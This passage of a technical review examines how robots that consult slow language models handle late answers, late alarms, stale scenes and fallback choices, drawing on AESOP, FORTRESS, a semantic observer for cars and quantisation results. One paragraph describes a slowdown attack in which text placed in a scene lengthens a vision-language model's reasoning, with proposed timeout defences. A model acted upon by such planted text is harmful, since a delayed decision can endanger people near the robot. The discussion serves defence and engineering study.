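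The engineer's choice of $K$ largely determines how much the robot gives up to keep its options open. A larger $K$ covers more of the slow answers, but it lengthens the stretch that the plans have in common and leaves less time to reach a landing site afterwards. In the example of the drone between two pads, raising $K$ from 1.5 to 2 seconds put one pad out of reach. AESOP also needs a horizon longer than $K$. GPT-4, the most accurate model that Sinha and colleagues tested, took 18.9 seconds on average to respond, nearly twice the 10-second horizon in the hardware test. With those settings, the planner could not have used GPT-4, however slowly the drone flew.

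## What happens when the decision arrives too late?

AESOP's planner keeps a shortlist of fallbacks within reach for $K$ steps after an alarm, but the decision can still come too late in four ways. The language model can take longer than $K$ steps to answer. The alarm can sound after the last useful fallback has gone out of reach. The answer can arrive on time but describe a scene that has since changed. The model can also be so slow that no plan can keep the fallbacks within reach until it answers. A faster language model would help with most of these, but not with a late alarm.

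### An answer that misses the deadline

With the real quadrotor's $K$ of 4.3 seconds, about one answer in twenty arrives late. If delays are independent, the chance of at least one late answer reaches 51 percent at 14 alarms. Setting $K$ at the 99th percentile would cut this to 13 percent, but the planner would have to keep the fallbacks available for longer. Real delays probably cluster, because an overloaded server or a weak signal slows several queries in a row, so a drone might fly for weeks without a late answer and then get three in one afternoon.

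No answer was late in the hardware flights, which Sinha and colleagues attribute largely to how seldom the drone queried the model. Luck alone could explain this, because with one query in each of the three anomalous scenarios, the chance of no late answer was 86 percent.

The published algorithm lists a latency of at most $K$ among its inputs, so it has no branch for a late answer, and the theorem doesn't cover one. If an engineer let it run past the deadline, the planner would keep solving the waiting problem. The recovery plans would no longer have to share a sequence of commands, but each would still have to begin with the same command as the normal plan. The robot can wait a little longer if such a command exists; otherwise, the planner has no solution.

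The earlier example of a drone between two pads shows how abrupt the loss can be. After waiting 1.5 seconds, the drone has just enough time left to reach either pad, each 5 metres away. If it hovers for another tenth of a second, it can fly only 4.8 metres in the remaining time and reaches neither. If it had picked a pad arbitrarily at 1.5 seconds, it could have reached that pad.

Sinha and colleagues leave this problem to future work. They ask whether software could determine a fallback by itself when the time runs out.

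### What a preset fallback saves and loses

A simple rule would be to name a preset fallback $y_0$ in advance and switch to it if no answer has arrived after exactly $K$ steps. The planner then receives

$$
y' = \begin{cases} y & \text{if the model's answer } y \text{ arrives within } K \text{ steps} \\ y_0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

A slow reasoner with this timer never exceeds $K$, so the theorem applies to $y'$. The proof requires only that the answer arrive in time and name a fallback on the shortlist, whether it comes from a language model or a timer. The robot therefore stays within its limits and reaches the preset region by step $T+1$ after the alarm, as it would have if the model had chosen that region.

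The preset has to be on the shortlist when the alarm sounds, and the planner may have left it off because other sites interfered less with the task. Engineers could rank all the sites beforehand and let the robot take the highest-ranked one on the current shortlist. They could also have the planner keep one site on every shortlist, but the drone could then never go further from that site than it can fly within its planning horizon. For the hardware quadrotor, with a 10-second horizon and a speed limit of 1 m/s, that distance is 10 metres.

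The robot doesn't always have to switch at $K$. At each later step, the planner can check whether some command still keeps every fallback open. If so, the robot can carry out that command and wait another step without losing the preset. Otherwise, it follows the rest of its stored plan to the preset. The proof covers waits only up to $K$, but in an open area a robot could often wait longer.

The timer can't judge what the scene means. If the preset landing site is a roof that is on fire, the drone still lands there. Suppose that one answer in twenty is late and that the preset is unsafe in one alarm in ten. If the two are unrelated, the timer sends the robot somewhere unsafe once in 200 alarms. They may well be related, though, because a crowded or confusing scene can both delay the model's answer and make the landing sites unsafe.

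The timer also brings back needless fallbacks. One keyboard in twenty would end the delivery, unless the software can still use a late answer. If the late answer is zero, the drone can resume its task, because the planner can start again from a state in which the preset is reachable. If the answer names another fallback, the planner can check whether the drone can still reach it. A drone between the two pads couldn't, because any move towards one pad puts the other out of reach.

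### An alarm that comes too late

A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 40 metres to stop. Its detector flags burning debris 35 metres ahead. Even if the language model answers instantly, the car is still moving at about 7 m/s when it reaches the debris, so a faster model could not make it stop in time.

This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that at least one fallback is always within reach. The car may well have had a valid plan to stop in its lane, but the planner can avoid only the obstacles it has on record, and the debris on the planned path was not among them. A recovery region can also contain a hazard that the planner has no record of. If the only landing site within reach has caught fire, the drone still has a fallback by the planner's definition, even though landing there is unsafe.

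The detector may also have had several chances before it raised the alarm. The car covered 2 metres per control step at 10 Hz, so if the debris came into view at 60 metres, the detector had ten steps to flag it before the car was too close to stop in time. A test that scores each image separately doesn't show how many of those steps pass before the first alarm. A miss in one frame also probably makes a miss in the next more likely, since the debris looks much the same in both, so the detector is less likely to catch the debris in ten steps than it would be in ten independent attempts.

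A narrow field of view can also delay the alarm. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied what driving models lose when engineers install them on a vehicle with different cameras and computers. In recordings of turns, the place where the car would be two seconds later was outside a moderately cropped camera image 79.7 percent of the time. A car moving at 10 m/s covers 20 metres in two seconds. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 10 metres to stop, so it can wait at most one second before braking, and less if the hazard enters the image later.

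The remedies for a late alarm are to drive more slowly where the robot can't see far ahead, add a camera, or lower the detector's threshold. A lower threshold causes more false alarms, which means more queries to the language model and more chances of a late answer.

### An answer about an old scene

AESOP's language model judges the observation that set off the alarm, and the detector doesn't run again unless the robot returns to normal flight. With the hardware settings, the drone can arrive up to 10 seconds after that observation, and the model may take 4.3 of those seconds to answer. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 14 metres in 10 seconds, so they could reach the blue box before the drone does even if every part of the system meets its deadline.

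The algorithm also has no step for changing the fallback once the model has picked one. If the quadrotor on the red box takes off a second after the alarm, the drone still goes to the blue box. It only misses a delivery in that case, but if a person were on the blue box, they could be hurt.

A different problem arises when the model answers zero. The drone returns to normal flight, and the detector starts checking observations again. The keyboard is still on the floor and absent from the record of normal scenes, so the algorithm as published would raise another alarm at the next step and query the model again. At 3.1 seconds per answer, a keyboard that stayed in view for 43 seconds would trigger 14 queries, enough that at least one answer would probably be late. In the actual flight, the drone sped up again after the verdict, and Sinha and colleagues don't describe a second alarm. They propose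 learning from the model's verdicts, which would avoid the repeated queries.

Running the anomaly detector throughout the wait isn't enough, because it gives one score for the whole scene and the original anomaly keeps that score high. A person who then walks onto the blue box may hardly change it. Comparing the object detector's phrases would work better. If "person on the blue box" is missing from the description the model judged but appears in the current one, the software can treat the model's answer as out of date.

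It would then have to query the language model again, and the planner reserves no time for a second query. A second wait of 4.3 seconds would leave the hardware quadrotor 1.4 seconds to reach a landing site, in which it could fly less than 1.4 metres.

### How much delay robots tolerate

In *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) delayed a robot's decisions in simulated manipulation tasks where things kept moving. The base delay represented a model that scores a fixed list of options in a single pass, and delays 10 to 20 times as long represented one that writes its decision token by token. The robot completed about 88 percent of tasks at delays of up to 5 times the base, 52 percent at 10 times and 28 percent at 20 times.

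A fivefold delay did not reduce the robot's performance, but doubling that delay lowered performance by 36 percentage points. An engineer who tested only moderate delays would have concluded that delay was harmless. These multiples don't carry over to a drone, because the delay at which performance falls depends on how quickly the scene changes.

Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a real car. They delayed the plans from LTF, a driving model that uses three cameras, on a 143-metre route with a right turn and a speed limit of 4 m/s. A safety driver took over when necessary.

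| Added delay | Typical age of the plan in use | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 s | 5 of 5 |
| 0.5 s | 1.59 s | 3 of 3 |
| 1.0 s | 2.34 s | 3 of 3 |
| 2.0 s | 3.88 s | 0 of 2 |

This is good evidence that delay itself caused the failures, because the model, the car and the route stayed the same, although there were only a few trips at each setting. At 4 m/s, a plan that is 3.88 seconds old is based on an image taken more than 15 metres back. The car was driving normally and had no anomaly to judge, so the test doesn't show how old a judgement about a blocked landing pad can be before it is too old to use.

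The danger of late output depends largely on how the robot uses it. In a driving simulator, Huang and colleagues gave SimLingo, a vision-language driving model, a deadline of 500 milliseconds, less time than it needs. The car held its last command whenever a plan was late, and it collided on 80 to 90 percent of routes. In another test, the researchers froze the camera image in random bursts of up to 1 or 3 seconds while the model kept replanning with the car's current speed and position. Collisions stayed close to their usual level, so the old image did little harm as long as the commands were fresh.

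This supports replanning at every step, as AESOP does, while the language model works on an old observation. The support is limited because a frozen image does little harm on a stretch of road where nothing changes, whereas an alarm is a sign that something may be changing.

Late output can leave a car stationary rather than cause a crash. ORION, another driving model, takes about a second per plan, so under the same 500-millisecond deadline it missed every scheduled call and the car never left the start. Adding software that lets a slow model plan in the background is also difficult. Huang and colleagues tried three such additions. Two failed before completing a route, and the third covered 7 percent of the route length and collided every time.

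The tests on the car also show that engineers can easily underestimate the delay if they measure only computing time. The driving model DriveVA took 1.03 seconds to compute a plan, but 1.50 seconds passed between the newest camera image and the finished plan. The extra time went to preparing images and waiting for the next one. By the time the car was using a plan, the image it was based on was typically 2.26 seconds old.

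AESOP's measured bound of 4.3 seconds covers only the language model's response time. Object detection, embedding and planning together add almost 0.08 seconds, which is more than one of the quadrotor's 0.05-second steps. An answer that barely meets the bound may therefore reach the motors a step or two late.

### A wait that no plan can cover

With a 4-second horizon and GPT-4's average delay of 18.9 seconds, the simulated quadrotor would have had to be on the ground almost 15 seconds before the decision on where to land arrived, so the planner has no solution.

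An average delay is also too low a value for $K$. Sinha and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 3.9 seconds for GPT-4's delays. If those delays followed a bell curve, the 95th percentile would be about 25 seconds. The same estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo gives 4.5 seconds, close to the measured 4.3. If flying to a landing site took another 2.5 seconds, as in the simulation, the planner would need a horizon of about 28 seconds, or 280 steps instead of 40.

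A faster computer might handle 280 steps, but it can't help a robot that has nowhere to wait for the decision. Suppose a drone has enough charge for 25 seconds of flight and hovers between two pads, each 8 seconds away, so it can wait for 17 seconds at most. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 4.3-second bound fits within that limit, but GPT-4's average response time doesn't, however far ahead the planner looks. A car approaching a railway crossing is in a similar position if it can't stop before the tracks and must not stop on them.

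If the robot does have somewhere safe to wait, the slow model becomes usable again. The drone can treat a holding zone as its only urgent fallback, fly there after an alarm, and wait until the model finishes. It makes no progress while it waits, and for most harmless alarms this will take longer than AESOP's method.

This is the only form of lateness that engineers can discover before the robot moves, by entering the model's latency into the planner and seeing whether a solution exists. Huang and colleagues recommend running this check first and comparing the accuracy of only the models that pass. In two of the four deployments they considered, the model with the best benchmark score was too slow. For a car with one camera that needed real-time control, no model met both the latency and the camera requirements.

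In tests on the researchers' own car, the two highest-scoring controllers, ReCogDrive and DriveVA, missed a 1.2-second deadline, and neither finished any of its five trips. Lateness doesn't fully explain those failures. ReCogDrive missed the deadline by only 4 milliseconds. DriveVA missed it on every plan, but in an earlier drive with seven takeovers, a rater who didn't know which controller was in use blamed only one of the takeovers on old commands.

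### When the language model delays the controller

AESOP's quadrotor queried a language model in a data centre, so running the model didn't slow the drone's own computer. Moving the model onto the robot removes the network delay, but the model may then use computing power needed by the software that keeps the robot safe while it waits for the model's answer.

Song and colleagues simulated a chip that ran the language model Qwen3-8B alongside a small learned controller. The controller had to produce motor commands at regular intervals, even while the language model was still working on a decision. When the chip finished each of the language model's long computations before starting other work, the controller missed 74 percent of its deadlines. Faster memory for the language model reduced this only to 72 percent, because the controller still had to wait for each computation to end.

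The misses fell to zero when the controller could interrupt the language model. The researchers divided each long computation into slices and allowed interruptions only between them, when the chip had no unsaved work. Motor control always went first, ahead of reading prompts and writing tokens. This version also chose its next action in a single pass instead of writing it out. The results come from a detailed simulation of a chip that nobody has built, but the same conflict is likely on any processor that can't interrupt a long job.

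On the quadrotor's computer, the planner runs on the main processor and a local language model would run mostly on the graphics processor, though the two would share memory. The object detector and the embedding model are also neural networks, so they would compete with the language model more directly. Keeping the detector running during the wait, to notice changes in the scene, would add work just when the language model is busiest.

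Missing a control deadline can be worse than getting the language model's answer late. AESOP's theorem assumes that the robot receives a new command at every step, and without one the robot may drift off the path that keeps its fallbacks available.

### What to do at the deadline

A latency bound measured in ordinary scenes may not hold in others. Han, Wu and Chen (2026) found in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* that text in the scene can lengthen a vision-language model's reasoning. They propose limits on time and tokens, with a monitor that tracks the elapsed time and the first words of the answer and enforces a hard timeout. As the limit approaches, the system would switch to a structured partial answer or to a smaller model that outputs only the decision. They did not test these defences.

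A token limit can be severe on a small computer. Under a 4.3-second limit, the first model Baumann and colleagues ran on a robot's computer could generate about 38 tokens after processing its prompt, but its average answer was 487 tokens long. With a cloud model, a token limit shortens generation time but doesn't bound network delay or server queue time, so the robot still needs its own timer.

When that time runs out, the software needs a default action. Du and Chan describe keeping the previous setting, which is reasonable when a language model adjusts a target speed every minute. After an alarm it is a poor rule, because it continues the action that the alarm has put in doubt, so a drone would still land on the burning pad.

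A fixed default is better, although it still doesn't take the scene into account. It needs no computation, and it preserves the motion guarantee if it is on the shortlist. In the quadrotor's room, the holding zone would be a better default than the blue box because it was free in every scenario, unlike the blue box.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* describes a series of fallbacks that starts with braking and ends with asking a human, who may take longer to answer than the language model did. The robot tries them in order until one succeeds. The language model's failure to respond doesn't trigger the fallbacks, so an engineer would have to add a timer. The engineer must also specify when a completed stop counts as a failure, because braking is supposed to be possible in every state, and the robot would otherwise brake and stay where it is.

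A ladder also takes time. The drone between the two pads has no time left at its deadline, so it could never try a second step. Ladders suit robots whose first step takes them somewhere they can wait safely.

Sinha and colleagues suggest using the model's intermediate text during the wait, which keeps some of the model's judgement. This requires a change to the prompt, because a model that reasons first and gives its number last won't have produced a number if the software cuts it off halfway. The model could instead write a provisional number first, then reason, then confirm or change the number.

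A provisional number is roughly as good as an answer without chain of thought, and GPT-4's direct answers missed more than a third of the dangers on the air-taxi scenes. That is poor for a main decision but may still be better than a timer, which uses no information about the scene. A provisional number doesn't help if the network has failed, because it never arrives either.

A smaller backup model on the robot covers the case where the decision arrives too late. It has to start when the alarm sounds, because at the deadline there is no time left to run a second model. It also has to do better than a fixed default. Llama 2, which did little better than guessing on the air-taxi scenes, would have added little. Current small models do better on some tests, though the local one in the humanoid benchmark often broke simple numerical rules.

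Song and colleagues describe a more complete arrangement for a robot arm. A small model scores a fixed list of task phases in one pass and attaches a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. A geometric check compares the chosen phase with the position of the gripper. If they agree, the software multiplies the arm's speed by

$$\alpha + (1 - \alpha)c$$

where $\alpha$ is a low minimum between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and a confidence of 0.5, for example, the arm moves at 60 percent of the commanded speed. If the check fails or a remote answer is still pending, the speed drops to the minimum. Low confidence also prompts a query to a larger model, and the arm uses the reply only if it still fits the current state. An answer that took too long therefore can't restart an action that no longer makes sense.

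The whole system completed 100 of 100 simulated grasping and transport tasks. It's unclear from that score how much the treatment of late answers contributed, and an arm, unlike a drone, doesn't risk falling from the air when it slows down. For a drone, the order of the decisions is the more useful part of the design. A small model could start when the alarm is raised, and its answer could replace the preset if it is ready in time and names a reachable fallback. The preset would remain for cases in which both models fail. Nobody has tested this combination with AESOP's planner.

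### Is stopping always safe?

Many fallback designs rely on stopping the robot. Verifying a braking manoeuvre in advance, as in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, shows only that the robot can stop. Its safety after stopping depends on what else is moving and how long it can stay there.

A quadrotor that stops in the air has to hover, which drains its battery. If it hovered for the full 4.3 seconds after each of 14 alarms, it would lose a minute of flight time and might not be able to reach its last landing site. It may also stop somewhere unsafe, such as just above a burning pad, where it would be in smoke and rising hot air that the planner's equations don't include. Cutting the motors would end the wait at once, but the drone would fall onto whatever was below.

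For a car in a live lane, stopping can itself cause a crash. Suppose the car stops on a motorway just beyond a bend, and the next driver is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², that driver needs 135 metres to stop. If the bend hides the stationary car until it is 100 metres away, the second car hits it at almost 19 m/s (about 67 km/h), even if the first car braked perfectly.

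The planner can miss this because of how engineers define a recovery region. A stationary car stays where it is, so "stopped in the lane" meets the formal condition if the motion model covers only the car itself. Once the model includes the traffic behind, the same state may fail the condition, in which case the car needs a hard shoulder or an exit as its recovery region. Reaching one takes longer than stopping, so the planner has to keep that option open from further back, which leaves the language model less time.

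Stopping is still a good default in many places. A warehouse arm can usually hold still without harm unless it is carrying something that leaks or burns, and a slow delivery robot can stop on a wide pavement. On a motorway, stopping in the lane should be one of the last options, used when the car can't reach the shoulder or the road ahead is blocked. In one trip, the same car may drive on motorways and on roads where stopping is safer, so its software has to update the default as the car's location changes, before an alarm, while there is still time to plan.

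## Can the slow reasoning be done in advance or made fast enough?

A language model that is too slow to consult after an alarm can still be useful if it does most of its reasoning beforehand. Engineers can also make the model answer faster, though this usually reduces its accuracy somewhat. FORTRESS, a 2025 system that shares three authors with AESOP, takes the first approach.

### Finding landing places before the alarm

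Engineers give FORTRESS short descriptions of places where a robot could wait or land, such as "empty flat roofs" for a drone or "vacant road shoulders" for a car. During normal operation, the robot periodically sends a camera image to Molmo, a VLM that can point to things in a picture, and Molmo returns the image coordinates of places that fit. The software uses the robot's depth camera to convert these coordinates into positions in space, then stores them. This lets FORTRESS find roofs in a district that nobody has surveyed, whereas AESOP's engineers had to choose every fallback location before the flight.

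In a simulated city, Ganai and colleagues found that some of the landing locations Molmo suggested were close to people or cars, and that others were so cramped that landing there would have taken complicated manoeuvres. The robot therefore needs a quick way to reject bad stored locations.

A reasoning model lists the kinds of danger the robot might meet, before the mission or when the robot enters a new area. Dangerous scenes vary endlessly, but most fall under a limited number of broad kinds. A burning roof and a hot chimney, for example, both come under "High Temperature". When the researchers asked Llama 4 Scout for 50 dangers to a drone in a city, its list included "Toxic Gas Leak", "Nearby Crane" and "Protests or Riots". The list began with almost exactly the five examples given in the prompt, which included "High Temperature" and "Near Human", so the researchers had anticipated some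 of the dangers themselves.

### Turning each danger into a fast test

The software embeds the name of each danger $\phi$ as a vector $e_\phi$. It also embeds $N$ descriptions of scenes in which the robot has operated safely. The distance $d$ between two vectors is 1 minus their cosine similarity, so a small distance means a similar meaning. Each danger gets its own threshold from the safe scenes:

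$$\Delta_\phi = \sup\left\{\delta : \text{at least } (1-\alpha)N \text{ safe scenes have } d(e, e_\phi) \ge \delta\right\}$$

With 100 safe scenes and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the sixth-smallest distance, so at most five safe scenes are closer to the danger than that. To test a position $x$, the software lists the objects within a set radius, embeds the list as $e(x)$ and computes

$$\theta_\phi(x) = \Delta_\phi - d(e(x), e_\phi)$$

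A positive value means the position is unsafe. If the threshold for "High Temperature" is 0.60, a burning roof at a distance of 0.45 scores +0.15 and fails, while a roof garden at 0.75 scores −0.15 and passes.

AESOP's fast detector flags anything far from the robot's normal record, whereas these tests flag only what is close to a named danger, so an unfamiliar keyboard on the floor should pass. The tests can also catch dangerous combinations of ordinary things, which were the hardest cases in the Tesla examples. Ganai and colleagues walked ANYmal, a four-legged robot, around a room under construction. The tests passed people and ladders as safe when they appeared separately. A person standing on a ladder, a scene absent from the safe recordings, triggered the danger "Worker Injury" because the robot might knock the ladder over.

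Adding dangers to the list can cause more false alarms because each test may reject a share $\alpha$ of the safe scenes. With ten dangers and $\alpha = 0.01$, the tests together could reject up to 10 percent of them. On written descriptions of drone scenes, however, the tests generally became better at separating safe from unsafe ones as the list grew from 1 danger to 50, after which their performance levelled off.

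### Planning around the worst danger

Once a monitor raises an alarm, FORTRESS looks for a path $\tau$ from the robot's position to one of the stored locations. Ideally, the planner would solve

$$\min_{\tau}\ \max_{h}\ \max_{x \in \tau}\ \theta_h(x)$$

where $h$ runs over all the listed dangers and the risk of collision. For each path, the planner finds the single worst value at any point and for any danger, and it prefers the path whose worst value is lowest. The path must also obey the robot's motion model and end in a small region around the stored location where the robot can stay. If one path scores −0.30 almost everywhere but +0.02 beside a fire, and another never rises above −0.05, the second wins even if it is longer. If the worst value is zero or less, the path passes every test.

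The drone's planner finds an approximate solution by random search. It grows a tree of short moves from the drone's position, discards moves that fail a test, and stops when a branch reaches the goal. An ordinary controller then follows the path. If the planner finds no path to one location that passes the test, it tries another location. It can also record which danger ruled out each option, and that record would help engineers investigate an incident.

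A path can pass at every waypoint and still be unsafe, because the straight line between two safe waypoints may cut through a danger zone. Ganai and colleagues prove a limit on the length of each move. If the robot must stay a distance $l$ from a hazard, strays at most $\eta$ from its path, and plans with the larger distance $l + \eta'$, then each move must be shorter than

$$2\sqrt{(l+\eta')^2 - (l+\eta)^2}$$

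With $l = 1.5$ metres, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\eta' = 0.2$, the limit is 1.15 metres. The real drone planned in moves of 0.1 metres.

This theorem applies only once the planner has found a path. Unlike AESOP's theorem, it doesn't guarantee that a fallback exists when the alarm sounds, because FORTRESS doesn't restrict the robot's normal flight to keep one within reach.

### Accuracy of the prepared tests

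Ganai and colleagues compared the tests with asking a language model directly whether each scene was safe. They used written scenes for a cargo boat and a driverless taxi, and recordings from ANYmal. Each set of tests used about ten dangers. The table gives the share of dangerous scenes each method caught and its balanced accuracy, which also depends on the share of safe scenes it passed.

| Method | Boat: caught | Boat: balanced | Vehicle: caught | Vehicle: balanced | ANYmal: caught | ANYmal: balanced |
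|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with Voyage AI embeddings | 97% | 0.97 | 81% | 0.89 | 59% | 0.73 |
| Tests with Qwen2 embeddings | 78% | 0.72 | 65% | 0.78 | 82% | 0.90 |
| Tests with OpenAI embeddings | 72% | 0.81 | 83% | 0.90 | 51% | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 79% | 0.76 | 100% | 0.61 | 89% | 0.64 |
| o3-mini, asked directly | 79% | 0.83 | 73% | 0.83 | 95% | 0.87 |
| o4-mini, asked directly | 72% | 0.76 | 88% | 0.86 | 100% | 0.85 |

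In each setting, the best embedding model had a higher balanced accuracy than the best language model, by 0.97 to 0.83 for the boat, 0.90 to 0.86 for the vehicle and 0.90 to 0.87 for ANYmal. But a different embedding model came first each time. OpenAI's was the best of the three for the vehicle and the worst for ANYmal, where it missed almost half of the dangers. Across all three settings, Voyage AI's embedding model averaged 0.86, only slightly above o3-mini's 0.84.

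Setting the thresholds requires only safe scenes, but choosing the embedding model requires testing it on dangerous ones. This partly undoes the advantage of a method meant for robots with little experience of failure.

Balanced accuracy also combines two kinds of error that matter differently for safety. On ANYmal, the best tests missed 18 percent of the dangers, while o3-mini missed 5 percent and o4-mini none. The tests had higher balanced accuracy because they raised false alarms on only 2 percent of safe scenes, compared with 20 percent for o3-mini and 30 percent for o4-mini. A false alarm does little harm when the robot can easily choose another path, so o4-mini's errors might be preferable there if it could answer in time. These language models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

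### What the robot still has to do after the alarm

Ganai and colleagues timed each step on a drone with a Jetson Nano, a small onboard computer.

| Step | When | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Find landing places with Molmo | Before the alarm | 5.82 s |
| List dangers with Gemini 2.0 Flash | Before the alarm | 3.68 s |
| List dangers with DeepSeek-R1 | Before the alarm | 12.76 s |
| List dangers with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before the alarm | 15.65 s |
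| Set thresholds | Before the alarm | 3.91 to 5.43 s |
| Run the danger tests | After the alarm | 0.011 s |
| Plan a path | After the alarm | 1.28 s |

FORTRESS does 13 to 27 seconds of work before the alarm, depending on the models, if the steps run one after another. The remaining danger tests use embeddings and are very quick. Asking o3-mini directly took 3.23 seconds per scene, and asking GPT-4o took 0.49 seconds, about 45 times as long as the embedding tests.

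Planning the path now causes nearly all of the delay. It takes 1.28 seconds on average, close to the 1.5 seconds that AESOP's simulations allowed for a language model. That delay ruined most recoveries when the planner ignored it. Planning times varied, with a standard deviation of 0.55 seconds. If they follow a bell curve, about one plan in twenty takes longer than 2.2 seconds, enough time for a drone flying at 10 m/s to cover 22 metres. A faster computer would help. Ganai and colleagues' method finds and stores landing places, and AESOP's planner could keep several of them within reach during the shorter wait, but the team didn't test the two methods together.

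In simulation, the drone had to land on a roof in a city where some roofs held people, fire engines, traffic cones or cars. FORTRESS produced safe plans more than 90 percent of the time and failed only when every roof had something unsafe on it. The planner based on AESOP's routed the drone close to hazards the planner couldn't represent. Another comparison planner kept 4 metres away from every detected object, harmless or not, and often found no path. These two failures support the main claim for FORTRESS, that a robot must identify which objects to avoid as well as locate them.

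The hardware test had five model buildings. One roof was on fire, one held a ladder and caution tape, one was a car park with two vehicles, one was empty, and one was a garden, where the drone landed. The test shows that the steps work together on a real machine, but the researchers describe only one landing, with cameras around the room tracking the drone's position.

### What preparation cannot cover

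Hodge and colleagues summarise FORTRESS's rule as treating a new fallback as safe if it isn't close to a known failure state. A danger missing from the list therefore passes by default. For example, a freshly tarred roof might trap a drone, but the nearest of the 50 entries from Llama 4 Scout is probably "Unstable Ground", which may or may not be close enough to trigger a test. AESOP's fast detector more often makes the opposite mistake of flagging harmless things because they are new. An engineer could run both kinds of check on possible landing places and prefer one that is familiar and doesn't resemble a listed danger.

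A stored location may also become unsafe later. A roof that was empty when Molmo saw it may have a maintenance crew on it two minutes later. FORTRESS partly deals with this by testing the location again after the alarm, but the test depends on an object detector that is less reliable at a distance. In the simulation, the drone therefore followed its path for at most 15 moves, or 7.5 metres, before it looked and planned again. In another example, a drone was heading for a landing place on the ground when a skydiver and a box came down towards the same spot, so it switched to a building. AESOP's published algorithm could not have made that switch.

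Some fallbacks depend on the robot's state as well as its location. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, gives the example of a robot carrying a mug. Setting the mug down is a sensible fallback only if there is a suitable surface within the arm's reach, and the robot can't determine that in advance for a room it is still moving through. FORTRESS is also limited in how it handles moving surroundings. It draws a fixed-radius zone around each hazard, so it doesn't account for smoke drifting downwind, and its goals can't move, so it can't handle merging into a lane of traffic.

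FORTRESS also does not decide whether an anomaly matters, which is part of the slow reasoner's job. It starts from an alarm that already calls for a fallback. The prepared tests could perhaps be used to make this decision too, by letting the robot continue if its normal route passes them all. But the robot would then ignore any anomaly outside the list, and engineers added the language model to handle those anomalies.

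### Questioning a model continuously

If a model is fast enough, it can run continuously instead of waiting for an alarm. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) proposes a VLM that checks a car's camera view once or twice a second. The model is NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and extra training on robot data. It receives five frames taken one second apart and answers with a single word, "Normal" or "Anomaly". If the answer is "Anomaly", a separate fail-safe system takes control. The VLM isn't involved in ordinary driving, so a slow answer doesn't delay the car's controls.

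The researchers report that the time per answer fell from about 25 seconds to about 0.5 seconds on a desktop graphics card. They tested the model on video clips from the British hazard-perception test, which checks whether learner drivers can spot developing hazards. In its best configuration, the model caught 51 of 66 hazards (77 percent). It also raised an alarm on 84 of 180 normal stretches of video (47 percent), so only 38 percent of its alarms were real. False alarms this frequent would make it hard for a car to finish a journey if each one triggered its fail-safe.

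Runwal and colleagues suggest requiring several alarms in a row before the handover. Requiring three would cut the false-alarm rate from 47 to 10 percent if errors were independent, but they aren't, because successive answers use overlapping video. Waiting for two more answers would also add about a second at two answers per second.

Runwal and colleagues set targets of catching at least 90 percent of hazards and having at least 80 percent of alarms be real. They report that the system meets the second target, but that result comes from a different test, on still photographs of damaged and undamaged roads, where 83 percent of the alarms were correct. Because 79 percent of those photographs showed damage, a model that always answered "Anomaly" would have done almost as well. On video, no configuration met either target. Runwal and colleagues describe the work as a feasibility study, haven't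 yet tested the system on a vehicle, and conclude that the observer must not be a car's only safety layer.

The paper also favours avoiding false alarms over avoiding missed hazards, arguing that the car's main software can handle what the observer misses. But semantic anomalies are the hazards that this software doesn't understand, and the paper's own hazard analysis rates a missed hazard as more serious than a false alarm.

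### What compression saves and loses

Quantisation stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits, so the processor has less to fetch from memory for each token. A 7-billion-parameter model occupies 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. On the Jetson AGX Thor, the smaller size would cut the minimum time to write 200 tokens from about 10 seconds to 2.6.

A model that writes only one word fetches its weights for writing only once or twice, so it has little to gain. The observer's video results show this:

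| Format | Bits per weight | Time per answer | Hazards caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 0.49 s | 77% | 60% |
| INT8 | 8 | 0.79 s | 76% | 61% |
| NF4 | 4 | 0.44 s | 11% | 69% |

The 8-bit version was slower than the original because the processor had to keep converting numbers between formats. The 4-bit version saved 0.05 seconds but missed almost nine hazards in ten. It still had the highest overall accuracy, because most of the video was normal and it rarely raised an alarm, so a team that compared only accuracy would have chosen it.

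Runwal and colleagues credit the fiftyfold speed-up to another 4-bit format, NVFP4, and a more efficient way of computing attention, the step in which the model relates each part of its input to the others. Their accuracy tables don't include NVFP4. The uncompressed model was just as fast with the improved attention alone, so compression can explain little of the gain. Shorter answers may explain much of it. Fetching 14 gigabytes for each token takes about 8 milliseconds on that graphics card, so a model could write about 3,000 tokens in 25 seconds, but the video tests allowed only three tokens.

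Compression doesn't always hurt performance so much. On the still photographs, the same 4-bit format caught 47 percent of the damaged roads, slightly more than the 8-bit version. In simulated manipulation tasks, Song and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 completed 90 percent of tasks at 16 bits and 86 percent at 4 bits. The 4-billion-parameter version completed 63 percent and the 1.7-billion-parameter version 41 percent. Compressing the large model therefore lowered the completion rate much less than replacing it with a smaller one. The losses depend on the task, the type of input and the compression method, so engineers have to test the compressed model on the robot's own task and count the hazards it misses.

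Shortening the prompt is less promising. With a shorter prompt, the 4-bit observer caught 6 percent of damaged roads, down from 47 percent with the full prompt. A minimal prompt produced no answers the software could read. Neither was faster than the full prompt.

### Answering without written reasoning

When the possible answers form a fixed list, a model doesn't have to write anything. The small decision model that Song and colleagues used reads the instruction, the robot's state and the descriptions of all the options together. It gives each option $k$ a score $z_k$ in one pass through the network, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

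$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

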